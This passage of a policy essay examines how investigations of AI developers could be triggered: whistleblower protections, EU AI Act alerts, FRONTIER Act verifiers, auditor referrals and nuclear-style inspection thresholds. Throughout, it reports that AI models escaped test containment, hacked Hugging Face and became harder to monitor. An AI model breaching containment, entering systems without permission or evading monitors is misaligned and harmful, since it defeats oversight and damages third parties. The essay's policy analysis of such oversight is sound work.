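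Whistleblowers also seem to improve investigations that do happen. Andrew Call and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, matched employees' complaints from government files with enforcement cases. Cases with a whistleblower started sooner and ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences. Employees may be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would explain some of the difference. But an insider who can tell investigators which meeting to ask about would plausibly save them months.

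Good evidence also supports inspections that an agency starts without a complaint, and it comes from a better research design. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected companies with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked, and found 9.4 percent fewer injuries at the inspected companies. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on complaints, which would be hard because complaints don't arrive at random.

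### What happens to people who complain

Dyck and his colleagues found that in 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person was fired, quit under pressure or had their job significantly changed. These employees had exposed large frauds under their own names, so the figure probably overstates the danger of an ordinary complaint. Surveys cover more ordinary cases, but their results vary more. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a research and membership group, found that 79 percent of American employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had faced retaliation, up from 44 percent in 2017. The increase is so large that the surveys may not have been measuring the same thing.

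Whistleblowers have often failed to win legal remedies for retaliation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report fraud, but requires them to file retaliation complaints with OSHA first. Richard Moberly examined the first three years of decisions in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) and found that employees won 3.6 percent of cases at OSHA and 6.5 percent of those that went on to an administrative judge. Many complaints failed on technical grounds, such as a missed deadline or an employer that the law did not cover, though some were surely weak.

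That history is relevant to AI because the main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also send retaliation complaints to the Labor Department first. An employee could go to court if the department took more than 180 days.

### The channels open to AI employees

California's SB 53 protects employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

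These protections are for "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who notices a model making strange connections may not qualify, and a contractor would not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. The state's older, general protection still covers any California employee who reports a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't help someone worried about a danger that no law forbids.

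SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give an employee who files a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it. The attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports the office receives, starting in 2027, but doesn't have to investigate any of them or reply to the people who sent them.

The proposed federal law would set a lower threshold, protecting people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal employees have had protection under the same test for decades, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and that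 version extends to contractors. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider the proposed law the strongest proposal so far.

Sayidali and colleagues apply the test to the Hugging Face intrusion. An OpenAI employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body would have had uncertain protection, because most laws for private-sector workers protect only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Under the bill, the employee would need only a reasonable belief in the danger to be protected. The bill covers what the company may do to the employee, but it would not require any agency to open an inquiry.

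Europe has come closer to requiring a response. In November 2025 the AI Office launched an encrypted tool for anonymously reporting suspected violations by providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered violations of the AI Act. The directive requires national authorities to follow up diligently on a report and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. If they take no appropriate action in that time, the whistleblower can go public and keep legal protection. Those deadlines bind national authorities, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, so a person who reports to it is protected against retaliation but apparently doesn't have the same right to an answer. It's also unclear how much the directive would help an employee dismissed in San Francisco.

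Companies that build products on someone else's model can also file a reasoned complaint with the AI Office under Article 89 of the AI Act. They may notice misbehavior that outsiders can't see, although they also depend on the developer for the model. (A panel of scientific experts can send the office formal alerts too.)

### A public complaint in California

The simplest way for outsiders to prompt a review is to make a public allegation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, when it alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging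 safety research, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place.

OpenAI was confident that it had complied. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests indicated this one could not. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

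No public finding on the allegation seems to have followed. The complaint rested on public documents and depended on the meaning of a few sentences, so a reasoned reply within ninety days would have been feasible. It would also have shown other developers how California interprets the law.

### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in the fall of 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to judge a claim of retaliation. On October 1, the company confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI had asked two safety research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

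An OpenAI spokesperson said an internal investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company later said that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, but it has not published the details. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quoted an internal memo as saying, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

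Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on October 8 in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny that they leaked a story about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. They say they stayed within the scope of their jobs and the company's norms while OpenAI was still working out its policies for an unprecedented investigation.

Each also described the reasons OpenAI had given. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He said he had never shared its intellectual property. OpenAI cited Wang's access to an executive's email. Wang replied that she had been given access for recruiting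 and had asked IT to remove it. She said she had once opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Later reports said OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. The company suspected them of passing on information about model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The article also mentions the recent arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company that had just dealt with suspected espionage might well react severely to disappearing messages. But people who discuss safety problems with outsiders also have innocent reasons to want privacy.

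Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence which account is right. OpenAI may have reasons it can't disclose without exposing the same secrets, and the three may not know everything the company found. METR declined to comment. An agency with a duty to review the case could question both sides in private and compel OpenAI to produce its investigation file. Disappearing messages would make the agency's work harder, whatever the reason for using them.

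Whistleblower law would probably not have settled the matter. SB 53 protects disclosures to government and to certain people inside the company, and the federal bill covers similar recipients. Neither covers disclosures to a private evaluator such as METR, so an employee who gives an evaluator the information it needs would have little protection under either if the company later decided that the employee had shared too much.

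Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI on October 29 and asked it to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes another passage in their letter, about a warning that two OpenAI employees reportedly gave executives months before the Hugging Face intrusion. The employees said that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If that account is accurate, the employees raised the problem inside the company, and no public body was required to hear their warning.

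### Where complaints fail

Some people file complaints out of self-interest. The man who petitioned NHTSA about sudden acceleration in Teslas had bet against the company's stock, as Tesla pointed out. NHTSA reviewed the crashes anyway and concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. A competitor of OpenAI or Anthropic would have an even stronger motive to complain, since a forced inquiry could delay a rival's model by weeks. But self-interested complainants can be right, and short sellers have exposed real frauds. It makes more sense for an agency to judge a complaint by its facts than by the complainant's motive, and to punish deliberate lies. Knowingly making a false statement to OSHA, for example, is already a crime.

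The volume of complaints is harder to handle. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the SEC's whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024, over half the total. AI makes such complaints easier to produce in large numbers and more convincing. Early in 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI. If an AI agency had to investigate every message it received, anybody with a chatbot could keep its engineers busy for a year.

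Confidentiality agreements reduce the number of good complaints. In 2024 a departing OpenAI researcher risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, which backed down after press coverage. That July, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's nondisclosure agreements (Reuters, *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024). An SEC rule forbids companies from interfering when people contact the agency about possible securities violations, and in January 2024 a JPMorgan subsidiary paid $18 million for breaking it. Federal trade secret law also lets people give trade secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. Neither protection covers an employee who reports conduct that is dangerous but legal.

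The hardest problem to solve may be that so few people know enough to complain. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a serious fault has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If a hundred people know, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99 percent. With ten people it is 40 percent, and with three it is 14 percent. Real employees don't decide independently, either. If they see coworkers escorted out of the building after talking to outsiders, they may all stay quiet. Korbak and colleagues say their dismissals have had this effect.

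It is also hard to keep a whistleblower anonymous in a small group. When only six people have seen a log, a company that receives a government demand for it knows roughly whom to suspect. Regular audits would help, because an investigator could request the log as one item in a routine audit, or send similar requests to several developers at once.

### A rule that could work for AI

The right to force a review should go to people who are likely to have inside knowledge, such as current and former employees, contractors, and outside evaluators who have had access to a developer's systems. A few designated public-interest groups should also have it, for complaints like the Midas Project's that rest on public documents. Everyone else, including competitors, could send tips that the agency could ignore. This would keep the number of mandatory reviews low enough for the agency to handle.

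The complainant should sign a statement giving specific facts and, where possible, the names of records that would confirm them. The agency would keep the signature from the company. It shouldn't require copies of documents, because taking them may expose the employee to a lawsuit, and investigators can demand them later. The employee also shouldn't have to identify a law that was broken. The statute should require the agency to open an inquiry if the facts stated would give reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or a substantial and specific danger.

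Within about three working days, the agency should order the company to preserve relevant records, and within thirty it should decide whether to open an inquiry. The designated groups could wait ninety days for a decision, as British consumer groups do. To make the agency take these deadlines seriously, the law could treat a missed deadline as a refusal and send the complaint to the reviewer automatically. That seems safer than the European approach of letting the whistleblower go public, because some complaints will describe weaknesses that others could exploit.

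An inspector general with a few technical staff and the power to order an inquiry would be a sensible first reviewer. A complainant could then ask a federal court to examine the agency's written reasons under seal, applying the same narrow review as in *Dunlop*. A company could still challenge excessive demands, but not the decision to open the inquiry.

Under this rule, either of the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring could have signed a statement that the company was testing its newest models without adequate monitoring, and named the executives who had dismissed the concern. Neither would have needed to predict the intrusion or show that it would kill anyone. According to Constantin, OpenAI has since said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than thirty hours ahead when it ran them on a replay of the incident. If one of the employees had been willing to sign, an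 inquiry that began when they first spoke up might have brought such monitors into use before July.

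## Referral by independent experts and auditors

Employees who report a danger may lose their jobs, and sometimes only a few know enough to report it. Outside experts and auditors should find it easier to speak up, since looking for problems is their job. The EU's AI Act lets a panel of scientists refer a model to the regulator. A bill in the US Congress would require referrals from organizations that developers hire to check their safety work, and a 1995 US law already requires referrals from accountants who audit public companies. In each case, an official decides whether to investigate.

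### How an EU inquiry starts

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It acts through the AI Office, which can begin an inquiry on its own initiative. National regulators can also ask it to act. A company that complains under Article 89 has to name the rule it thinks the developer broke.

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The panel doesn't have to allege that anyone broke a rule. The Act presumes that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent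 Experts* (2026) explains.

The second ground would mostly be useful against a developer that had crossed that threshold without telling the Commission. The first could cover a model that escaped from its test environment without anyone breaking a rule.

An alert must name a contact at the developer and describe the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add other information it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of all members, so an alert from the 60-member panel needs 31 votes. Not voting has the same effect as voting no. If only 40 members voted, 31 of them, or 78 percent, would have to agree. The panel could make this easier through a silence procedure, in which members who raise no objection by a deadline count as agreeing.

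The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers. If it asks for more information, the alert becomes incomplete again. Before acting, the office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the board's approval.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer |
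| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate the model itself, with access that may include source code |
| 93 | The Commission can tell the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 94 | The developer has procedural rights, such as a chance to respond before a decision against it |

Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the developer's documents prove insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, and the Act lists a qualified alert as the main trigger for this. An alert could therefore lead fairly directly to tests of the model.

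But under Article 90, the Commission "may" use these powers after an alert and is not required to. If the AI Office decides not to use them, it closes the alert. The implementing regulation requires the office to give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for information, and to report such decisions to the AI Board. It contains no similar requirement for a closed alert. The experts who raised the concern may therefore never learn why the office dropped it, although a developer facing a measure under the Act is entitled to know the grounds.

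The two-week limit is still better than no limit. Most American agencies can leave a referral unanswered indefinitely. But two weeks is a short time for a small office. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### The sixty experts

The Commission appointed the panel on June 1, 2026, for renewable two-year terms. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the experts' alerts from August 2025, during the year before it gained full investigative powers. But applications didn't close until September 2025, and the panel existed for only the last two months before the Commission gained those powers.

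Most members work at universities. The European Commission's list includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has often warned about its dangers, and two former OpenAI employees, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, an evaluator that has tested models for OpenAI.

During their terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interest that might compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The rule doesn't exclude former employees, and it isn't clear how it treats a member whose employer has a contract with a developer. The regulation also doesn't require a member with such a tie to abstain from voting on that developer's model, though the panel's own rules could.

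A stricter rule would exclude many of the people who understand how frontier models fail, because they have worked for a developer or alongside one. Without them, the panel might miss the importance of a technical detail, as NHTSA's staff did with the ignition switch. Publishing members' ties and keeping conflicted members out of particular votes seems a reasonable compromise. Developers might also complain that the panel is biased against them, since some members have publicly argued for tighter regulation. The 31-vote requirement gives a company some protection from a few determined critics.

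The panel depends more on the AI Office than on the industry. The office helps run the panel's secretariat, and the Commission appoints the panel's members and chair. The Commission pays experts for tasks the AI Office requests, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid.

The panel also can't demand documents from a company. If a third of the members agree, the expert leading a task can ask the AI Office to request information, but the office may refuse. Even if it agrees, only that expert and the appointed contributors, normally two, may see what the company sends. The other members would presumably have to vote on an alert without seeing the evidence. They know more about AI than most outsiders, but not necessarily about what happened inside a particular company.

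The panel does not appear to have issued an alert by the end of November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions none, although the panel had held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Members instead suggested questions for the AI Office to ask OpenAI and Anthropic. That was probably more useful than an alert, because the office was already questioning the companies. An alert would matter more if the office were reluctant to act.

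### The first information requests

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with the two companies about the summer's hacking incidents by July 31, two days before its enforcement powers began. Voluntary cooperation had already proved slow. The Next Web reported that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June.

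According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on August 24. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Commission had not sent requests to every developer, because it had been in close dialogue with some. She did not name the recipients.

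OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. By mid-October the office had judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Commission then asked how many times models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

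None of this required the Commission to open a formal investigation. SEC staff need a formal order before they can compel anyone to answer. In the EU, a company can already be fined for refusing an information request or answering it misleadingly, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. Less therefore depends on the decision to open an investigation in Brussels than in Washington. A hesitant Commission could gather evidence for months without publicly committing itself to a case.

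Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds violations, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

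### Models under test

The companies could raise a serious legal objection, because Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped during development (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office won't enforce the AI Act during testing but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so the intrusion would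 count as affecting the EU market.

The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real-world conditions", but this may not help the Commission. The Act defines the phrase as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a planned trial better than an escape.

Article 55 gives the Commission a stronger argument because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. A developer could hardly meet that duty if it ignored everything that happened before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion is also harder to invoke for a model that was already on the market when it misbehaved in a test.

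If the Act applies only after a model has escaped and affected the EU, the AI Office couldn't investigate a near miss that stayed inside the company, or perhaps an attack that harmed only Americans. Article 55 would let it ask about both, provided the underlying risk extended to the EU. An alert from the panel wouldn't settle which argument is right, because experts can't give the office powers it lacks under the Act.

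### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, which would also limit state AI laws, relies on experts with much better access. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan and four other members from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still in committee in September. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

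The bill would require each "very large" developer to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer would count as very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, employees and systems. At least every six months, it would judge whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its risk of causing a catastrophe.

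The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the verifier to send its reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company couldn't negotiate a softer version before the government saw it. If new information invalidated an earlier favorable finding, the verifier would have seven days to say so.

The strictest duty applies when a verifier determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill uses the same casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophic risk as California's SB 53. After a referral, the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model, but doesn't have to. The bill sets no deadline for answering a referral. The Secretary must justify an emergency order in writing, but the referral provision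 doesn't require an explanation for declining to issue one.

The 72-hour deadline starts only when the verifier makes its determination, so a verifier that keeps studying the evidence never has to refer anything. The Hugging Face intrusion probably wouldn't have triggered the duty to refer, because a verifier might have found it alarming without concluding that mass deaths or a billion dollars in damage were imminent. The verifier could still have chosen to refer any violation of the bill's verification rules to the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general.

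The bill doesn't appear to give anyone a separate power to open an investigation. The summary by Rep. Trahan's office describes emergency orders, civil penalties and hearings, but no subpoenas or civil investigative demands. The nearest equivalent is the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident. The verifier would conduct the assessment, and the Under Secretary and the US attorney general could obtain the verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials on request.

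This would reduce the need to open a formal investigation to get the developer's own records. It wouldn't help much with getting information from a cloud provider, a former employee or a smaller developer with no verifier. An agency that suspected the verifier had missed something would also have to rely on another verifier or on other agencies' existing enforcement powers. A short section authorizing the Under Secretary to subpoena documents and testimony would fix this.

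### What happened when auditors had to report

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, is an older version of the same idea. It applies when a public company's auditor finds signs of an illegal act. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows. The auditor must also go to the full board if the act materially affects the company's financial statements, senior managers haven't dealt with it properly, and the auditor expects to have to resign or depart from its standard report as a result.

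The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to give its own report to the SEC.

GAO counted only 29 such reports to the SEC between 1996 and mid-2003, a period that included the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Arthur Andersen's chief executive later testified to Congress that the firm, Enron's auditor, had told the company's audit committee about possible illegal acts on November 2, 2001. The SEC had opened a formal investigation two days earlier.

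The low number of reports doesn't prove that auditors were hiding fraud, because Section 10A gives managers a strong reason to fix a problem before anyone has to tell the SEC. If the threat always worked, there would be no reports. But auditors, despite their access to the books, exposed only a tenth of the corporate frauds that Dyck and his colleagues studied. Some auditors probably missed the fraud, while others may have seen warning signs and avoided drawing the conclusion that would have forced them to act.

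The SEC can penalize an auditor that stays silent. In 2005, KPMG paid $22 million to settle charges, including a claim under Section 10A, over its audits of Xerox. But the settlement came years after the audits, so the threat of losing a client may have felt more immediate at the time.

| | EU Scientific Panel | FRONTIER Act verifier | Section 10A auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is referral mandatory? | No | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, if management fails to act and the other conditions hold |
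| How soon? | No deadline | 72 hours after the verifier's determination | One business day after the board fails to confirm its own notice |
| Who pays the expert? | The Commission, for tasks it requests | The developer | The company |
| What must the recipient do? | Decide within two weeks | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would report straight to the Secretary without first waiting for the company's managers and board, which removes one weakness of Section 10A. This makes sense for AI because a dangerous model may do its damage in hours, whereas a company can correct its accounts some weeks late.

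### Paying the verifier

A verifier that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to resolve doubts in the developer's favor. Probably fewer than ten companies would count as very large under the FRONTIER Act, so losing one client could ruin a verifier. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules. It also requires the revocation of a verifier's license if the verifier approves a developer whose safeguards turn out to be inadequate, but it lets developers choose their verifiers.

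An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are hired and supervised affects what they report. Factories there had selected and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some factories to a new system, in which auditors were also assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that others would recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and their factories went on to pollute less.

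The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgment about catastrophic risk. Even so, a similar system for AI would be simple to set up. The Under Secretary could charge developers a fee, assign each one a verifier, and rotate the verifiers every few years. A second verifier could repeat a sample of the tests.

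An evaluator can be independent of a developer and still lack access to it. METR, for example, has had to rely on developers' cooperation to learn what happened inside the companies. A verifier paid by the government and with a legal right to records would be better placed than either METR or the Scientific Panel.

The law should also make it safer to refer a case than to stay quiet. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over harm from a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. That protection seems not to cover a developer's lawsuit over a false alarm, because no catastrophe would have occurred. Section 10A handles this better by barring private lawsuits against auditors over what they say in their reports to the board. A verifier that makes a referral in good faith needs similar protection.

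### When officials ignore a referral

Even a well-informed, independent expert can't do much if the official who receives the referral is unwilling to act. The Commission might hesitate for fear of American retaliation. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google in July. A Commerce Secretary might be reluctant to investigate a company they are close to.

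Requiring an inquiry after every referral would solve this, but it would also let private verifiers and part-time advisers commit public investigators to a case. A safer rule would presume an inquiry, which would start automatically two weeks after a referral unless the official declined in writing, with reasons that the experts and an inspector general could read. The official would keep the final decision but could no longer avoid it by doing nothing. Two weeks is too long for an imminent catastrophic risk, so the Secretary should have to answer those referrals within 72 hours, the same time the bill allows the verifier.

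The Scientific Panel's threshold also seems too high for a step that only asks the AI Office to look into a concern. Requiring support from ten of the 60 members, including some with the relevant technical expertise and none with ties to the developer, would be enough to screen out an individual's grievance. Those ten should be able to see the evidence under the same confidentiality rules as the lead expert. The panel could keep its majority rule for statements made on behalf of all its members.

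## Automatic thresholds

Even when experts refer a case, an official usually decides whether to investigate it. An automatic threshold is meant to remove that discretion by requiring an inquiry whenever a specified event happens. For example, when a civilian aircraft crashes in the United States, the law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to establish the probable cause, regardless of its members' interest in the accident or the airline's political connections.

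An automatic trigger has four parts: something to measure, such as deaths or a bank's capital; a cut-off; a legal duty to act when a case crosses the cut-off; and a body with the staff and legal powers to carry out that duty. The cut-off is the most visible part, but a flaw in any of the four can make the trigger fail.

### Thresholds that only decide who is covered

Most numerical thresholds in AI laws determine which companies the law covers. The FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. California's SB 53 uses the same figure. A company that crosses this threshold has to publish and report certain information, but crossing it does not trigger an investigation.

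These coverage thresholds still affect investigations, because a developer below the line has no duty to report an incident. The U.S. House bill requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years, but only allows them to be raised. The sponsors presumably wanted to avoid burdening small companies as computing gets cheaper. But better algorithms could let a company build a dangerous model with, say, 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and Congress would then have to pass a new law to cover it. The EU's AI Act is more flexible. Its lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it.

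### How close a reactor came to an accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to match the size of an inquiry to the estimated risk, using a system set out in Management Directive 8.3 (NRC, 2023). After an event at a reactor, staff answer a list of questions, such as whether a safety system failed or whether other plants might have the same fault. If any answer is yes, analysts estimate the conditional core damage probability. This is the chance that the event would have ended with damage to the reactor core, given what happened and which equipment was out of service at the time.

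If the estimate is below one in a million, the event normally gets no extra inspection. Above that, the response grows with the estimate. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an advocacy group that has tracked near misses at US reactors, gives the approximate multiples in the first column of the table.

| Increase in the chance of core damage | Response | Who investigates | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
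| 10 times | Special inspection | Usually experts from the NRC's regional office | Regional administrator |
| 100 times | Augmented inspection team | Regional experts, with help from headquarters or elsewhere | Regional administrator, after consulting headquarters |
| 1,000 times or more | Incident investigation team | Experts with no significant past involvement with the plant, where possible | Executive Director for Operations |

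The NRC can send its largest team to a plant that released no radiation and hurt nobody, because it measures how close the plant came to an accident. An AI law that allowed investigations only after deaths would not cover similar near misses.

An incident investigation team also works like a safety inquiry. It has to establish the probable cause and consider whether the NRC's own actions before the event were adequate, but it doesn't assess whether the plant violated NRC rules. It normally has 45 days to deliver its final report, which the NRC publishes.

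Managers have some discretion in applying the NRC's numerical thresholds, which *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023) calls "recommended". The ranges for the three kinds of team overlap so that managers can choose between them when the risk estimate is uncertain. If analysts can't put a number on the risk, managers rely on the list of questions and their understanding of the event. Regional managers must contact headquarters promptly if the estimate is one in 100,000 or more, but the estimate alone doesn't determine which team is sent.

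The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Processes for Deploying Reactive Inspection* (2023) is the best available evidence on how the system works in practice. From January 2018 through July 2022, NRC staff recorded 112 screenings of events at power reactors. Ten led to special inspections, and none led to either of the larger teams. The auditors found another 28 screenings that staff had filed incorrectly, three of which led to special inspections. In total, about nine percent of the 140 screenings resulted in a team.

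Staff told the auditors that the screening questions were too broad and subjective. Basic terms, such as "loss of safety function", confused some of them. Two of the four regional offices kept their own lists of events that normally didn't need screening. One region sent teams after four of its 21 recorded screenings and another after none of its 16, though these numbers are too small to show that the regions applied different standards.

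The written records were also weak. In 55 of the 112 forms, staff hadn't justified all their relevant "no" answers, which keep an event from going further. The NRC had withheld all but one of the 140 forms from the public, so outsiders couldn't check whether its decisions were right. Managers worried that publishing the forms could cause unnecessary fear when the agency decided not to send a team. The auditors checked the paperwork and guidance but not whether each decision was right, so the audit doesn't show that the NRC missed a dangerous event.

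The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) counted 14 special inspections in 2010, one more than the auditors found in over four and a half years. The drop might mean that managers had become more reluctant to send teams, or that reactors had become safer. Several reactors had also closed in the meantime.

The NRC accepted the audit's three recommendations and reports that the inspector general closed two of them in January 2024. The NRC Office of the Inspector General says the agency has since committed to reviewing the directive's effectiveness every five years, starting in January 2025.

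An AI agency couldn't copy the probability table, because there is no accepted way to calculate how likely a model's escape was to end in catastrophe. Reactor analysts, by contrast, have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. The NRC's criteria for security events may be more useful. Under them, managers consider the largest team after an "actual intrusion into the protected area", without having to estimate a probability. A comparable criterion for AI would be whether a model had entered a computer system without permission, which an investigator could usually determine from logs.

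### Banks that look healthy until they fail

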